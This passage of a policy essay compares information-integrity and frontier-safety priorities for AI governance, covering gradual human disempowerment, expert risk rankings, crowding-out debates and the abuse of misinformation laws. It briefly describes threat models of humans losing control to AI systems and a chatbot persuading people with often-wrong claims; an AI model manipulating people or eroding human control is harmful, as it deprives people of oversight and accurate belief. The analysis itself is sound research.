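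Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that damage can spread worldwide within weeks, but it also shows that economies can recover from it within a few years.

If accumulative risk is real, protecting information is part of preventing catastrophe, and a government that ignored it would be neglecting existential risk by its own standards. Jedlička's point arguably strengthens this argument, because people can only repair damage they know about. But the trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a cyberattack, so securing the power grids would also have prevented the collapse. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI along with a network of bodies that watch how smaller harms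 add up in different sectors, which supports addressing both information and technical risks.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could permanently lose influence without a triggering event or a scheming AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people. A company needs workers, and customers with wages. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

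AI could remove that need. Once it does most jobs better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. As wages disappear, the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies. It then resembles an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their work. The companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which makes them richer still. Each system that might have restrained the others is under the same pressure. Eventually people can no longer control resources or affect decisions, and they may struggle to meet even their basic needs.

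A similar argument applies to culture. Harmful ideologies used to have a natural limit, because one that destroyed its followers had nobody left to spread it. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, an ideology could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed its human followers. AI might also produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them.

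The argument is a challenge both to people who put technical safety first and to people who put information first. Each AI system could follow its instructions faithfully while society as a whole drifted away from what people want, so solving the technical problem of control would not be enough. Accurate information would not be enough either, because citizens might understand exactly what was happening to them but be unable to apply pressure by striking, since nobody needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that asking the state to protect people from AI-driven culture could backfire, since it would give the state great power over how citizens understand the world just as the state was coming to depend on them less. That is a serious problem for any version of the information-first view that relies on governments to regulate content.

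All of this depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role. Yet labour's share of American income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the thinking, which AI can now do too. Jedlička criticises them, as well as Kasirzadeh, for assuming that society would slide towards disaster with little resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect economic pressure to weaken it, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

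Specialists in catastrophic risk have started to take the idea seriously. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control alongside more familiar dangers and concludes that managing it depends in large part on how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Tests on individual models would miss most of this risk.

### Can a divided public pass safety rules?

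If a public divided over the evidence will not support safety rules, as the information-first view holds, that would apply to all of these dangers. Barnett and Scher partly concede this. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and one of the questions they list is how to create a common understanding of AI's risks.

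American climate policy is a reasonable test, because Republicans and Democrats have disagreed for decades about the basic facts. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap greenhouse-gas emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties still disagreed about climate change, but the chemical industry had substitutes to sell and supported the agreement, and most households would barely notice it.

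The Inflation Reduction Act, also from 2022, spent heavily on clean energy and passed without any Republican votes, so a divided country can evidently pass a large climate law. Keeping such a law may be harder, since a Republican Congress cut short many of its tax credits in 2025.

Rules that make a few AI developers test their models look more like the Kigali Amendment than like a cap on emissions, because few voters would bear any cost. California and New York both passed frontier-safety laws in 2025, while the country was deeply polarised. That July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. A worldwide halt, however, would require people to give up benefits they can see to avoid a danger that many of them doubt, possibly for decades and under several governments. Agreement about the evidence probably matters a great deal for a halt of that kind.

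The most urgent decisions may not involve the public. Christiano said that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If he is right about how little time there is, agreement on the evidence among the staff of those two companies matters more than agreement among voters.

### Safety researchers who work on collective knowledge

Some people work on improving what societies know because they worry about catastrophe. Lukas Finnveden, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *What's important in "AI for epistemics"?* (2024) that AI able to do most human work would change how people discover facts, make forecasts and spread information. He wants to influence that change early, so that people making important decisions have better-informed and less biased beliefs. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, made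 a related proposal in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). In it, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that developers speed up particular uses of AI, including tools for forecasting, judging evidence and negotiating agreements, so that these arrive before the most dangerous capabilities.

This work addresses part of the objection about time, because ministers could be using a good forecasting tool long before a school reform had any effect on voters. But the British persuasion experiments showed that a chatbot can persuade people with claims that are often wrong, so a tool that seems to explain the evidence well may just be good at convincing people. Developers would need to test such tools on questions whose answers later become known, and publish the failures along with the successes.

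Finnveden and Forethought mainly want better reasoning about hard questions, whereas the UN's principles deal much more with journalism, advertising and hate speech. A government could fund forecasting tools and do nothing for local news, or the reverse. The forecasting tools are more directly related to preventing a catastrophe, but they would mostly help officials and researchers who are already looking for evidence, and do little for a town divided over whether to believe its engineers.

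## How do experts and the public rank these risks, and does one crowd out the other?

Experts on AI risk rate false information almost as severe, on average, as dangerous AI capabilities, but they think dangerous capabilities are much more likely to cause a catastrophe. In experiments, people who read about catastrophic risks from AI don't become less worried about its present harms. There is much less evidence about whether one concern takes money, staff or legislative time from the other.

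### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed ranking. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions to the subject. They first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

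The study covered 24 categories of risk, from discrimination to environmental harm. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was to occur by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, which the researchers deliberately left vague.

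The levels run from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Substantial harm (3) includes 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and severe harm (4) includes up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to choose the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

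Three of the 24 categories concern information. "False information" covers AI systems that unintentionally produce or spread falsehoods. "Disinformation and influence" covers the deliberate use of AI for propaganda, surveillance or censorship. "Loss of consensus reality", which is the closest of the three to a loss of shared facts, covers personalised misinformation that leaves people seeing only what fits their beliefs.

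| | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Same, with mitigations | Experts who chose it as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% | 21.6% or less |
| Disinformation and influence | 3.44 or less | more than 5% | 5 to 10% | 22.1% |
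| Loss of consensus reality | 3.44 or less | more than 5% | 5 to 10% | 21.6% |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The 7% comes from the trade publication PPC Land. The limits in the last two rows follow from the rankings, since neither category was among the five most severe risks and false information had the lowest score of those five. With mitigations, experts put every risk above 5% but only five above 10%, none of them an information risk.

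### Similar averages, different chances of catastrophe

False information and dangerous capabilities may not be equally serious, even though their mean severity differs by only 0.05 points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the mean is a weighted average of the five severity levels, so very different risks can have the same mean. For example, a risk with an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of catastrophe scores 3.4, the same as a risk with a 60% chance of substantial harm, a 40% chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophe.

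The average also treats every step on the scale as equal, so going from severe to catastrophic counts the same as going from negligible to minor, even though the difference in money is far larger. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the minimum on the scale, the 12.8% chance of one from false information represents an expected loss of $12.8 billion, and the 21.5% chance from dangerous capabilities represents $21.5 billion. The lower levels add almost nothing if they too cost only their minimum. The expected loss from dangerous capabilities would then be about 68% higher than from false information, even though their severity score is only 1.5% higher.

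The confidence intervals for these two risks overlap slightly, between 16.9% and 18.1%, but the experts probably do see a difference. Assuming the two sets of ratings are independent, the gap of 8.7 percentage points has a plausible range of roughly 2 to 15 points. The difference between false information and power centralisation, which the experts gave an 18.0% chance of catastrophe, is less certain. All these ranges reflect how much the experts' answers varied, so they don't show whether the whole field is too worried or not worried enough.

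By the panel's estimates, mitigation would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a little under half for each risk, or about 6 percentage points for false information and 9 or 10 for dangerous capabilities. If both efforts cost the same, spending the money on dangerous capabilities would prevent more catastrophes. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask what the measures would cost or which of them would work, and different experts may have imagined very different policies.

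### Problems with comparing the scores

The scale puts a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and a "global breakdown of truth and trust" on the same level. Taken literally, this values each life at $100,000, whereas American regulators typically use a figure above $10 million. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths. In that case, the scale would understate the worst information harms. It could also overstate milder ones, since a financial loss alone is enough for the top level.

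The scale's top level also includes extinction, which puts it in the same category as an expensive market crash. This matters because much of the case for ranking catastrophe higher depends on irreversible harm. Forecasting tournaments that set a much higher bar, such as 800 million deaths, produced probability estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The experts' 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of the danger that most worries people who hold the frontier-safety view.

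Experts also rated severity only in fields they said they knew. Of the 272, 71 claimed expertise in false information and 120 in dangerous capabilities, so partly different groups of people rated the two risks. Disinformation researchers may know more about their subject than biosecurity specialists do, but they may also have chosen it because it alarmed them. Many participants volunteered, which probably made the whole panel more worried than the wider field.

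Some experts' comments suggest that they counted harms that belong in other categories or that AI did not cause. One justified a high rating for false information by citing Australia's scam losses of about $10 billion a year, although fraud had its own category. Another, writing about the loss of consensus reality, pointed to the cost of the war in Ukraine and to deaths from differences of opinion during the pandemic. A more sceptical expert thought that AI falsehoods could add only limited harm, because people already believe so much misinformation from other sources.

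Asking experts for their top concerns avoids some of these problems, because every expert saw all 24 risks and could pick up to three. Information harms rank higher on this measure, with disinformation and influence third and loss of consensus reality tied for fourth. Splitting information harm into three categories may therefore have hidden how many experts worry about it. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts picked at least one of those two risks, depending on how many picked both. But frontier risks are also split, and between 26.8% and 48.4% picked "dangerous capabilities", "weapons and cyberattacks", or both. The information and frontier categories also overlap, since the study's definition of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion and manipulation.

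### Surveys that ask a different question

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and elsewhere estimated the severity of global risks over the next two years and the next ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years, behind geoeconomic confrontation, in which countries use trade and sanctions as weapons. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th. Over ten years, misinformation and disinformation ranked fourth and adverse outcomes of AI ranked fifth.

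A reader could cite the two-year list for the information-first view and the ten-year list for treating the two concerns as roughly equal. Neither list is strong evidence, because misinformation need not involve AI and the adverse outcomes of AI could include misinformation. The forum also asked only about severity, so an expert could give an unlikely risk a high score.

The public also worries about false information. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether each of several problems was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. In the median country, 72% called the spread of false information online a major threat, slightly more than said the same about the global economy, terrorism or climate change. The list did not include AI. People could also call every problem a major threat, so the survey measured how widespread each worry was,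 not what people wanted their government to do first.

### The claim that catastrophe is a distraction

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning behind complaints like this one:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows AI companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.
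2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. **So** talk of existential risk distracts from the harm that AI does today.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm about existential risk, and some of the money could pay for work on present harms. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, as they do in other industries, but tobacco and energy companies usually used their influence to play down risks.

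Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks. Companies also have reason to address present harms, since a scandal can damage their brands. Google, for instance, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes that year but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

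The paper concludes that the crowding-out argument is largely unsupported, though it accepts that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend time cleaning training data, and someone worried about extinction might consider that work useless. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

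The weakest part of their case is the evidence that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, because it might have grown more without the focus on catastrophe. Suppose spending on present harms rises from $10 million to $15 million while catastrophe is in the news, but would otherwise have reached $20 million. The distraction has then cost $5 million, even though spending rose. Nobody can directly observe what would have been spent, so a rising total does not refute the crowding-out argument.

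*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Those connections could reduce the competition between the two. Like Kasirzadeh, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. If so, some of the money spent on reducing present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

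### What happens when people read about catastrophe

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim directly in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans before collecting the data. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised the benefits of AI. Participants then said how concerned they were about various risks.

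People were much more worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about existential risks. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which suggests that worry is not a fixed quantity.

This is good evidence about how people respond to news, but the experiments measured public concern after brief exposure to headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also give every risk a high score, whereas a finance minister with £50 million to spend or an editor with one front page has to choose between risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández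 and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Where money, staff and laws have gone

Perhaps the clearest sign of crowding out comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks rather than on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the work of a public body with scarce technical staff. But it doesn't show that Britain as a whole did less about information, because researchers at the same institute led the large British experiments on AI persuasion, and a separate regulator, Ofcom, covers online platforms.

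In the United States, work on information integrity lost support for a different reason. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation. Officials said they were protecting free speech and did not say they needed the money for frontier safety, so these cuts are poor evidence that fear of catastrophe crowds out other work.

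By the end of 2025, 28 US states had laws on deepfakes in politics, while only California and New York had frontier-safety laws, which address catastrophic risks. That counts against the idea that talk of extinction has taken over lawmaking. But the number of laws is a rough measure of effort, because a state can copy another state's short deepfake law, while a frontier-safety law may take months of negotiation with the companies it covers.

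Charitable funding is also hard to interpret. In 2023 a group of American foundations launched Press Forward with a pledge of more than $500 million over five years for local news. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, invited applications for about $40 million in technical safety grants. The amounts cover different periods and purposes, and they come mostly from different donors. A foundation that has always supported newspapers would probably not have funded research on controlling AI agents, so its grants may not reduce funding for that research.

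A better test would follow individual funders and regulators over time. If an agency hired ten specialists in biological weapons and its media team shrank by ten in the same budget, that would be much stronger evidence of crowding out than two national totals. Knowing the agency's plans before the new hires would also help, since the media team might have shrunk anyway.

### Could putting information first crowd out safety work?

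If putting information integrity first means giving it the largest share of a fixed budget, less is left for everything else. How much this harms safety work depends on whether it needs the same people as information work. A grant to a local newspaper doesn't occupy engineers who can test frontier models. But if a regulator has ten such engineers and assigns six to check what chatbots tell voters, only four remain to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The conflict would be smaller if the engineers could run both sets of tests on the same model in the same week.

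The experts in the Delphi study gave general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the highest responsibility for almost all the risks. Work on information integrity and work on other AI harms will therefore often need attention from the same companies and officials. Saeri and colleagues point out that protections built into a model can reduce several risks at once, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. Such protections involve less competition for resources than separate media-literacy and biosecurity programmes drawing on the same fund.

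California's record is only weak evidence that information laws crowd out safety laws. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed deepfake bills and vetoed a frontier-safety bill. He objected that the safety bill could burden AI companies and that it overlooked dangers from smaller models, but he did not say the deepfake bills had made it unnecessary. He signed a different frontier-safety bill the following year.

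Political support may be scarcer than legislative time. Suppose 60 members of a 100-seat parliament support outside testing of frontier models, but 15 of them think disinformation rules threaten free speech. A government that puts both measures into one bill could lose those 15 votes and end up with 45. It could pass the testing rules in a separate bill, even if it considered information integrity the more important problem.

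## Who decides which facts are protected?

A government cannot protect facts until somebody has identified them. The free-expression objection to the information-first view is that whoever does this may be wrong, or may come under the control of people who want to suppress certain claims. Both dangers grow as the policy gets higher priority. Someone who makes this objection can agree that falsehoods are seriously harmful, but thinks an official power to correct them could do more harm.

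Suppose an office rules on 1,000 claims a year and wrongly rejects a true claim in 2% of its rulings. Each of those 20 mistakes hides a true claim from a tenth of the public, which is roughly like hiding two true claims from everyone. Then a new government makes protecting information its top priority. The office now rules on 10,000 claims a year, and platforms must remove whatever it rejects, so nine people in ten never see it. At the same 2% error rate, the office makes 200 mistakes, which is roughly like hiding 180 true claims from everyone, or 90 times the earlier harm.

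It would also stop far more falsehoods, so this arithmetic alone isn't a reason to reject it. But the error rate would probably rise above 2%. People have more reason to try to capture a more powerful office, and its staff will find fewer of their own mistakes if nobody can read the claims they rejected.

Hiring better experts reduces honest mistakes but gives little protection against capture, because the next minister can replace the experts. The US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022, suspended it within weeks after an outcry, and dissolved it that August. If the board had survived, Donald Trump's appointees would have taken it over in January 2025, along with any powers it had gained by then.

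### Laws that governments used against critics

In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years. Courts have since jailed people for talking about events that did happen. The opposition politician Ilya Yashin got eight and a half years for a broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, and the journalist Maria Ponomarenko got six years for a post about the bombing of a theatre in Mariupol.

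Singapore's 2019 law is much milder. It lets any minister order a person to attach a correction to a false statement, and the original usually stays in place so readers can compare the two. But opposition politicians were among the first to receive these orders, and they could go to court only after asking the minister to reconsider.

The Philippines prosecuted Maria Ressa for online libel, so her case is not strictly about misinformation. Rappler published its story about a businessman four months before the president signed the online libel law in 2012, so prosecutors treated the correction of one misspelled word in 2014 as a new publication. They did not have to show that the story was false, because Philippine law presumes that a defamatory statement is malicious even if it is true.

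Ressa's appeal is still before the Supreme Court, and she needs its permission to travel abroad. According to *Supreme Court Demands Maria Ressa's Explanation for Unauthorized Hague Trip* (Murcia, 2026), the court ordered her on 9 December 2026 to explain a visit to The Hague. It had approved a trip to Amsterdam, but she reportedly also testified at the International Criminal Court in the trial of former president Rodrigo Duterte.

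The same court has recently made online libel harder to prove in some cases. Newsbytes.PH's *SC clears woman of cyber libel over Facebook posts about Quezon mayor* (2026) reports that the court acquitted a woman who had criticised a mayor. When a statement concerns an official's public conduct, prosecutors must now prove "actual malice", which generally means that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was. This may not help Ressa, because the man who complained about Rappler's story was not an official. Uy's *Actual malice must be proven in cyber libel cases vs gov't officials* (2026) adds that press freedom groups have long objected to the law's use against journalists.

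These cases don't show that misinformation laws cause repression. Russia jailed critics long before 2022, and the Philippine authorities repressed critics without a misinformation law. But such a law gives the authorities a convenient charge, which probably matters most in countries where courts and newspapers still have some independence. Banning a false claim doesn't always lead to wider censorship, either. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and has a free press, but its law protects the record of one exceptionally well-documented crime. An office that could keep adding to its list of protected facts would be much more dangerous.

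Suppression can also fail to achieve its aim. *Why Information Refuses to Be Controlled* (Bateman and Wanless, 2025) discusses Charles I of England, who tried to control pamphlets in the 1630s and had the ears of some religious propagandists cut off. This made him more unpopular, and civil war followed. The war had many other causes, so the example is only suggestive.

### Official facts that changed

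In January 2020, police in Wuhan made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a reprimand for making false comments. He had warned colleagues about patients with an illness resembling SARS. The police withdrew the reprimand in March, six weeks after he died of COVID-19.

Institutions with better intentions also made mistakes. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization posted, under the word "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July 2020, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise the danger of airborne transmission, but the WHO did not clearly accept it until 2021. YouTube's policy at the time was to remove medical claims about the virus that contradicted the WHO. It might therefore have removed a video in which an engineer made the same argument as the signatories, who could publish theirs in a medical journal.

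Facebook made the slightly different mistake of treating an open question as settled. In February 2021 it began removing posts that called the virus man-made, and in May it stopped, as American intelligence agencies re-examined the question. Investigators still disagree about where the virus came from. Officials are especially likely to make Facebook's mistake in an emergency, when they want everyone to follow the same advice.

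Health agencies can fairly reply that they have to give advice before the evidence is complete, and that changing it later is a sign of honesty. This is a good defence of giving advice, but it doesn't justify removing the arguments of people who disagree, which may help improve the advice.

### The US government's position since 2025

The second Trump administration has adopted the free-expression objection as policy. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, along with references to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion.

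*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) never specifically mentions misinformation. But NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI lists information integrity among its twelve risks, so the practical effect of revising the framework depends on whether NIST changes that document too. In August 2026, more than a year after Trump's plan, the web version of the framework still carried a notice that a new version was in progress.

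The administration has not dropped the subject altogether. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) also lists a possible guideline on evaluating deepfakes in forensic evidence, and the Action Plan calls for the government to buy only AI that "objectively reflects truth". A purchasing official will have to decide whether a chatbot does that, and the administration sees the same difficulty in other people's policies. This power is narrower because it covers what the government buys, not what people may say. But a company that sells the same model to all its customers may change it for all of them to meet the government's requirement.

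The administration has also used immigration law. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans* (2025) records that on 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "responsible for censorship of protected expression in the United States". In December the State Department applied them to five Europeans, whom it accused of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress opinions. PBS's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms* identifies them as Thierry Breton, the EU's former commissioner for digital affairs, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate or disinformation. One of those leaders, Imran Ahmed, is a lawful permanent resident of the United States, according to Poynter (2026).

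The complaint against Breton has some substance. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Trump, then a presidential candidate, on X, Breton sent Musk a public letter about the platform's duties under EU law and the spread of harmful content. The European Commission said it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. When an official sends a letter like this just before such an interview, people have good reason to worry about capture.

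But the policy reached well beyond officials. *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (Masnick, 2026), a highly critical account, describes plans to deny visas to fact-checkers, content moderators and disinformation researchers. A coalition of researchers sued in March 2026. *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the policy on 14 July, finding that it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. Boasberg wrote that researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation". The case continues, and *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a page by the researchers' lawyers, lists the policy as on hold and says they have asked the judge to clarify the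 order.

Deciding who counts as a censor is also a judgement about speech, and officials can abuse that power just as they can abuse the power to decide what counts as misinformation. In a similar dispute, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Media Matters, an American group that reported on advertisements appearing beside antisemitic posts on X. A court blocked the demand. In October 2025 an appeals court refused to lift the block, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Won't Stay Injunction In Dispute With FTC* (2025).

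At the United Nations, the United States objects more to global AI governance in general than to information integrity in particular. The Action Plan proposes using American influence in UN bodies to promote innovation and counter China. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The following February, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the scientific panel that Ressa and Bengio now co-chair.

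### Rules about conduct

Many supporters of information integrity share the worry about censorship. Their usual reply is that governments can regulate how people and companies behave without ruling on what is true. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promote human rights online, takes roughly this approach. (Trump ordered the United States to leave it in January 2026, along with 65 other international organisations.)

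The Freedom Online Coalition's *Blueprint on Information Integrity* recommends that platforms explain how they choose what each user sees, label bots and AI-generated content, and give researchers data. It also recommends that AI answers show their sources and that governments protect privacy and support independent media, public archives and civic forums. To enforce a rule on labelling bots, a regulator has to find out whether a program runs an account, but doesn't have to judge what the account posts.

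The blueprint asks governments to regulate content as well as conduct. It calls for "adequate regulations to protect citizens against harmful content and interactions online", while protecting free expression, so somebody would have to decide which content is harmful. It would also give both government authorities and researchers access to platform data. The coalition wants limits on official access to personal data, but a government that jails journalists may not respect them.

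Rules about identity carry a similar danger. If everyone had to prove who they were before posting, fake accounts would be easier to find, but it would also be easier to identify and punish a doctor who warns of a new disease. The blueprint itself says that people who publish information have good reason to fear reprisals. A system that confirmed an account belonged to a real person, without revealing which one, would be safer.

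Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, argues that states should address the causes of disinformation instead of filtering it out afterwards, much as an environmental agency might stop pollution at the factory. Buzzell largely dismisses the complaint that this is paternalistic because it treats adults as unable to judge for themselves, but accepts that it may involve more interference than removing posts does. For example, a government that breaks up a dominant platform doesn't rule on any post, but it does choose which platform to break up and could target one that criticises it.

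### Independent bodies and competing sources

Governments can also leave factual questions to bodies they don't control, such as courts, universities and statistics offices. But these bodies can easily lose their independence, as Argentina's national statistics institute did. The government began replacing the institute's staff in 2007, and official inflation was soon around 10% a year, while many private economists put it above 20%. In 2011 officials began fining economists who published their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whose immunity protected them, then released an average of the private figures every month. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013.

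Argentines could still learn roughly how fast prices were rising because several people were measuring them. If each of three bodies has a 10% chance of being captured over ten years, and their risks are unrelated, the chance that all three will be captured is 0.1%. If the same ministry funds all three, that chance could be close to 10%. Money for new sources therefore helps most when it comes from different funders and no single official can withdraw it.

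### Do fair procedures protect shared facts?

These replies make abuse less likely, but they don't guarantee that people will agree. In the town split over whether its dam is safe, good procedures would let residents who trust the radio host learn who pays him, read the engineers' measurements and choose between three local newspapers. They might still believe him, and one of the newspapers might take his side because its readers want it to.

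Fair procedures protect people's chance to find out about the dam, but the information-first view usually requires more. On that view, people must accept some of the same facts before they can govern AI. A government that wanted to guarantee such agreement would have to put pressure on people who dissent, which would expose it to the free-expression objection. The policies that best withstand the objection are therefore the ones that offer the least assurance of agreement.

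Governments can protect some facts without punishing anyone who disputes them. They already certify vote counts, register births and publish inflation figures. Argentina's false figures did harm, but the fines were worse, because they could have stopped people from discovering that the figures were false. Official records that anyone may check and contest would cover many of the elementary facts that Arendt wanted to protect, though not predictions about AI.

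### Would frontier safety concentrate power too?

A government that put frontier safety first would also need powers that it could abuse. If developers needed a licence to release a powerful model, officials could refuse one to a company that had annoyed them. They could also let the largest companies shape rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Secrecy would make such abuse harder to detect. A safety agency has good reason not to publish how a model helped to design a pathogen, but outsiders then cannot check whether the model helped.

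An American dispute gives some idea of the danger. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, declared that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security. The company had refused to drop its limits on military uses of its Claude models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that in April an appeals court declined to suspend the decision. This was a purchasing decision, and governments may choose their suppliers. A licensing office would have more power, because it could stop a company from selling to anyone.

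Safety regulators do have the advantage of asking narrower questions. A second laboratory can confirm whether a model can break into a test network, although deciding how much of that ability is too much remains a judgement. Safety rules would also bind a few companies directly, while rules about false claims can bind everyone who speaks. Newspapers can report that a licensing office favours the minister's friends, but an office that decides which reports are false could suppress reports of its own misconduct.

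Secret test results are the weak point in that comparison. People can often see that a platform has deleted a post, and they can complain, but a company that loses its licence because of classified evidence may not know what to dispute. Independent experts with security clearance could repeat the tests, and the company could appeal to a judge who can see the results. These safeguards would reduce that danger without publishing instructions for a weapon.

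## What do information-integrity policies require, and do they work?

Most newer information laws require companies to label AI content, assess risks and share data, but don't regulate whether individual posts are true. That makes them harder to abuse than laws against false news, but there is little evidence that they work. Most labels on AI content come from people who weren't trying to deceive anyone, and researchers are still struggling to get the data they need to evaluate Europe's main platform law. Media-literacy lessons and payments to news outlets can help, though their effects depend heavily on how they are designed.

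### From judging posts to regulating systems

*Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that 37 of the UN's 193 member states had laws against false information online in 2016. By 2023, 102 states had a total of 151 such laws. The first countries to pass them tended to be poorer and less free, but the number of laws is now growing fastest in the West. Chesterman counted the laws but did not study how governments enforce them.

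*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) covers national laws from 1995 to 2025 and finds that countries with different legal traditions now use broadly similar measures, including transparency duties for platforms, remedies for people harmed and provenance requirements. But common-law countries more often have administrative bodies assess content, while civil-law countries more often involve courts, which are usually harder for a minister to control.

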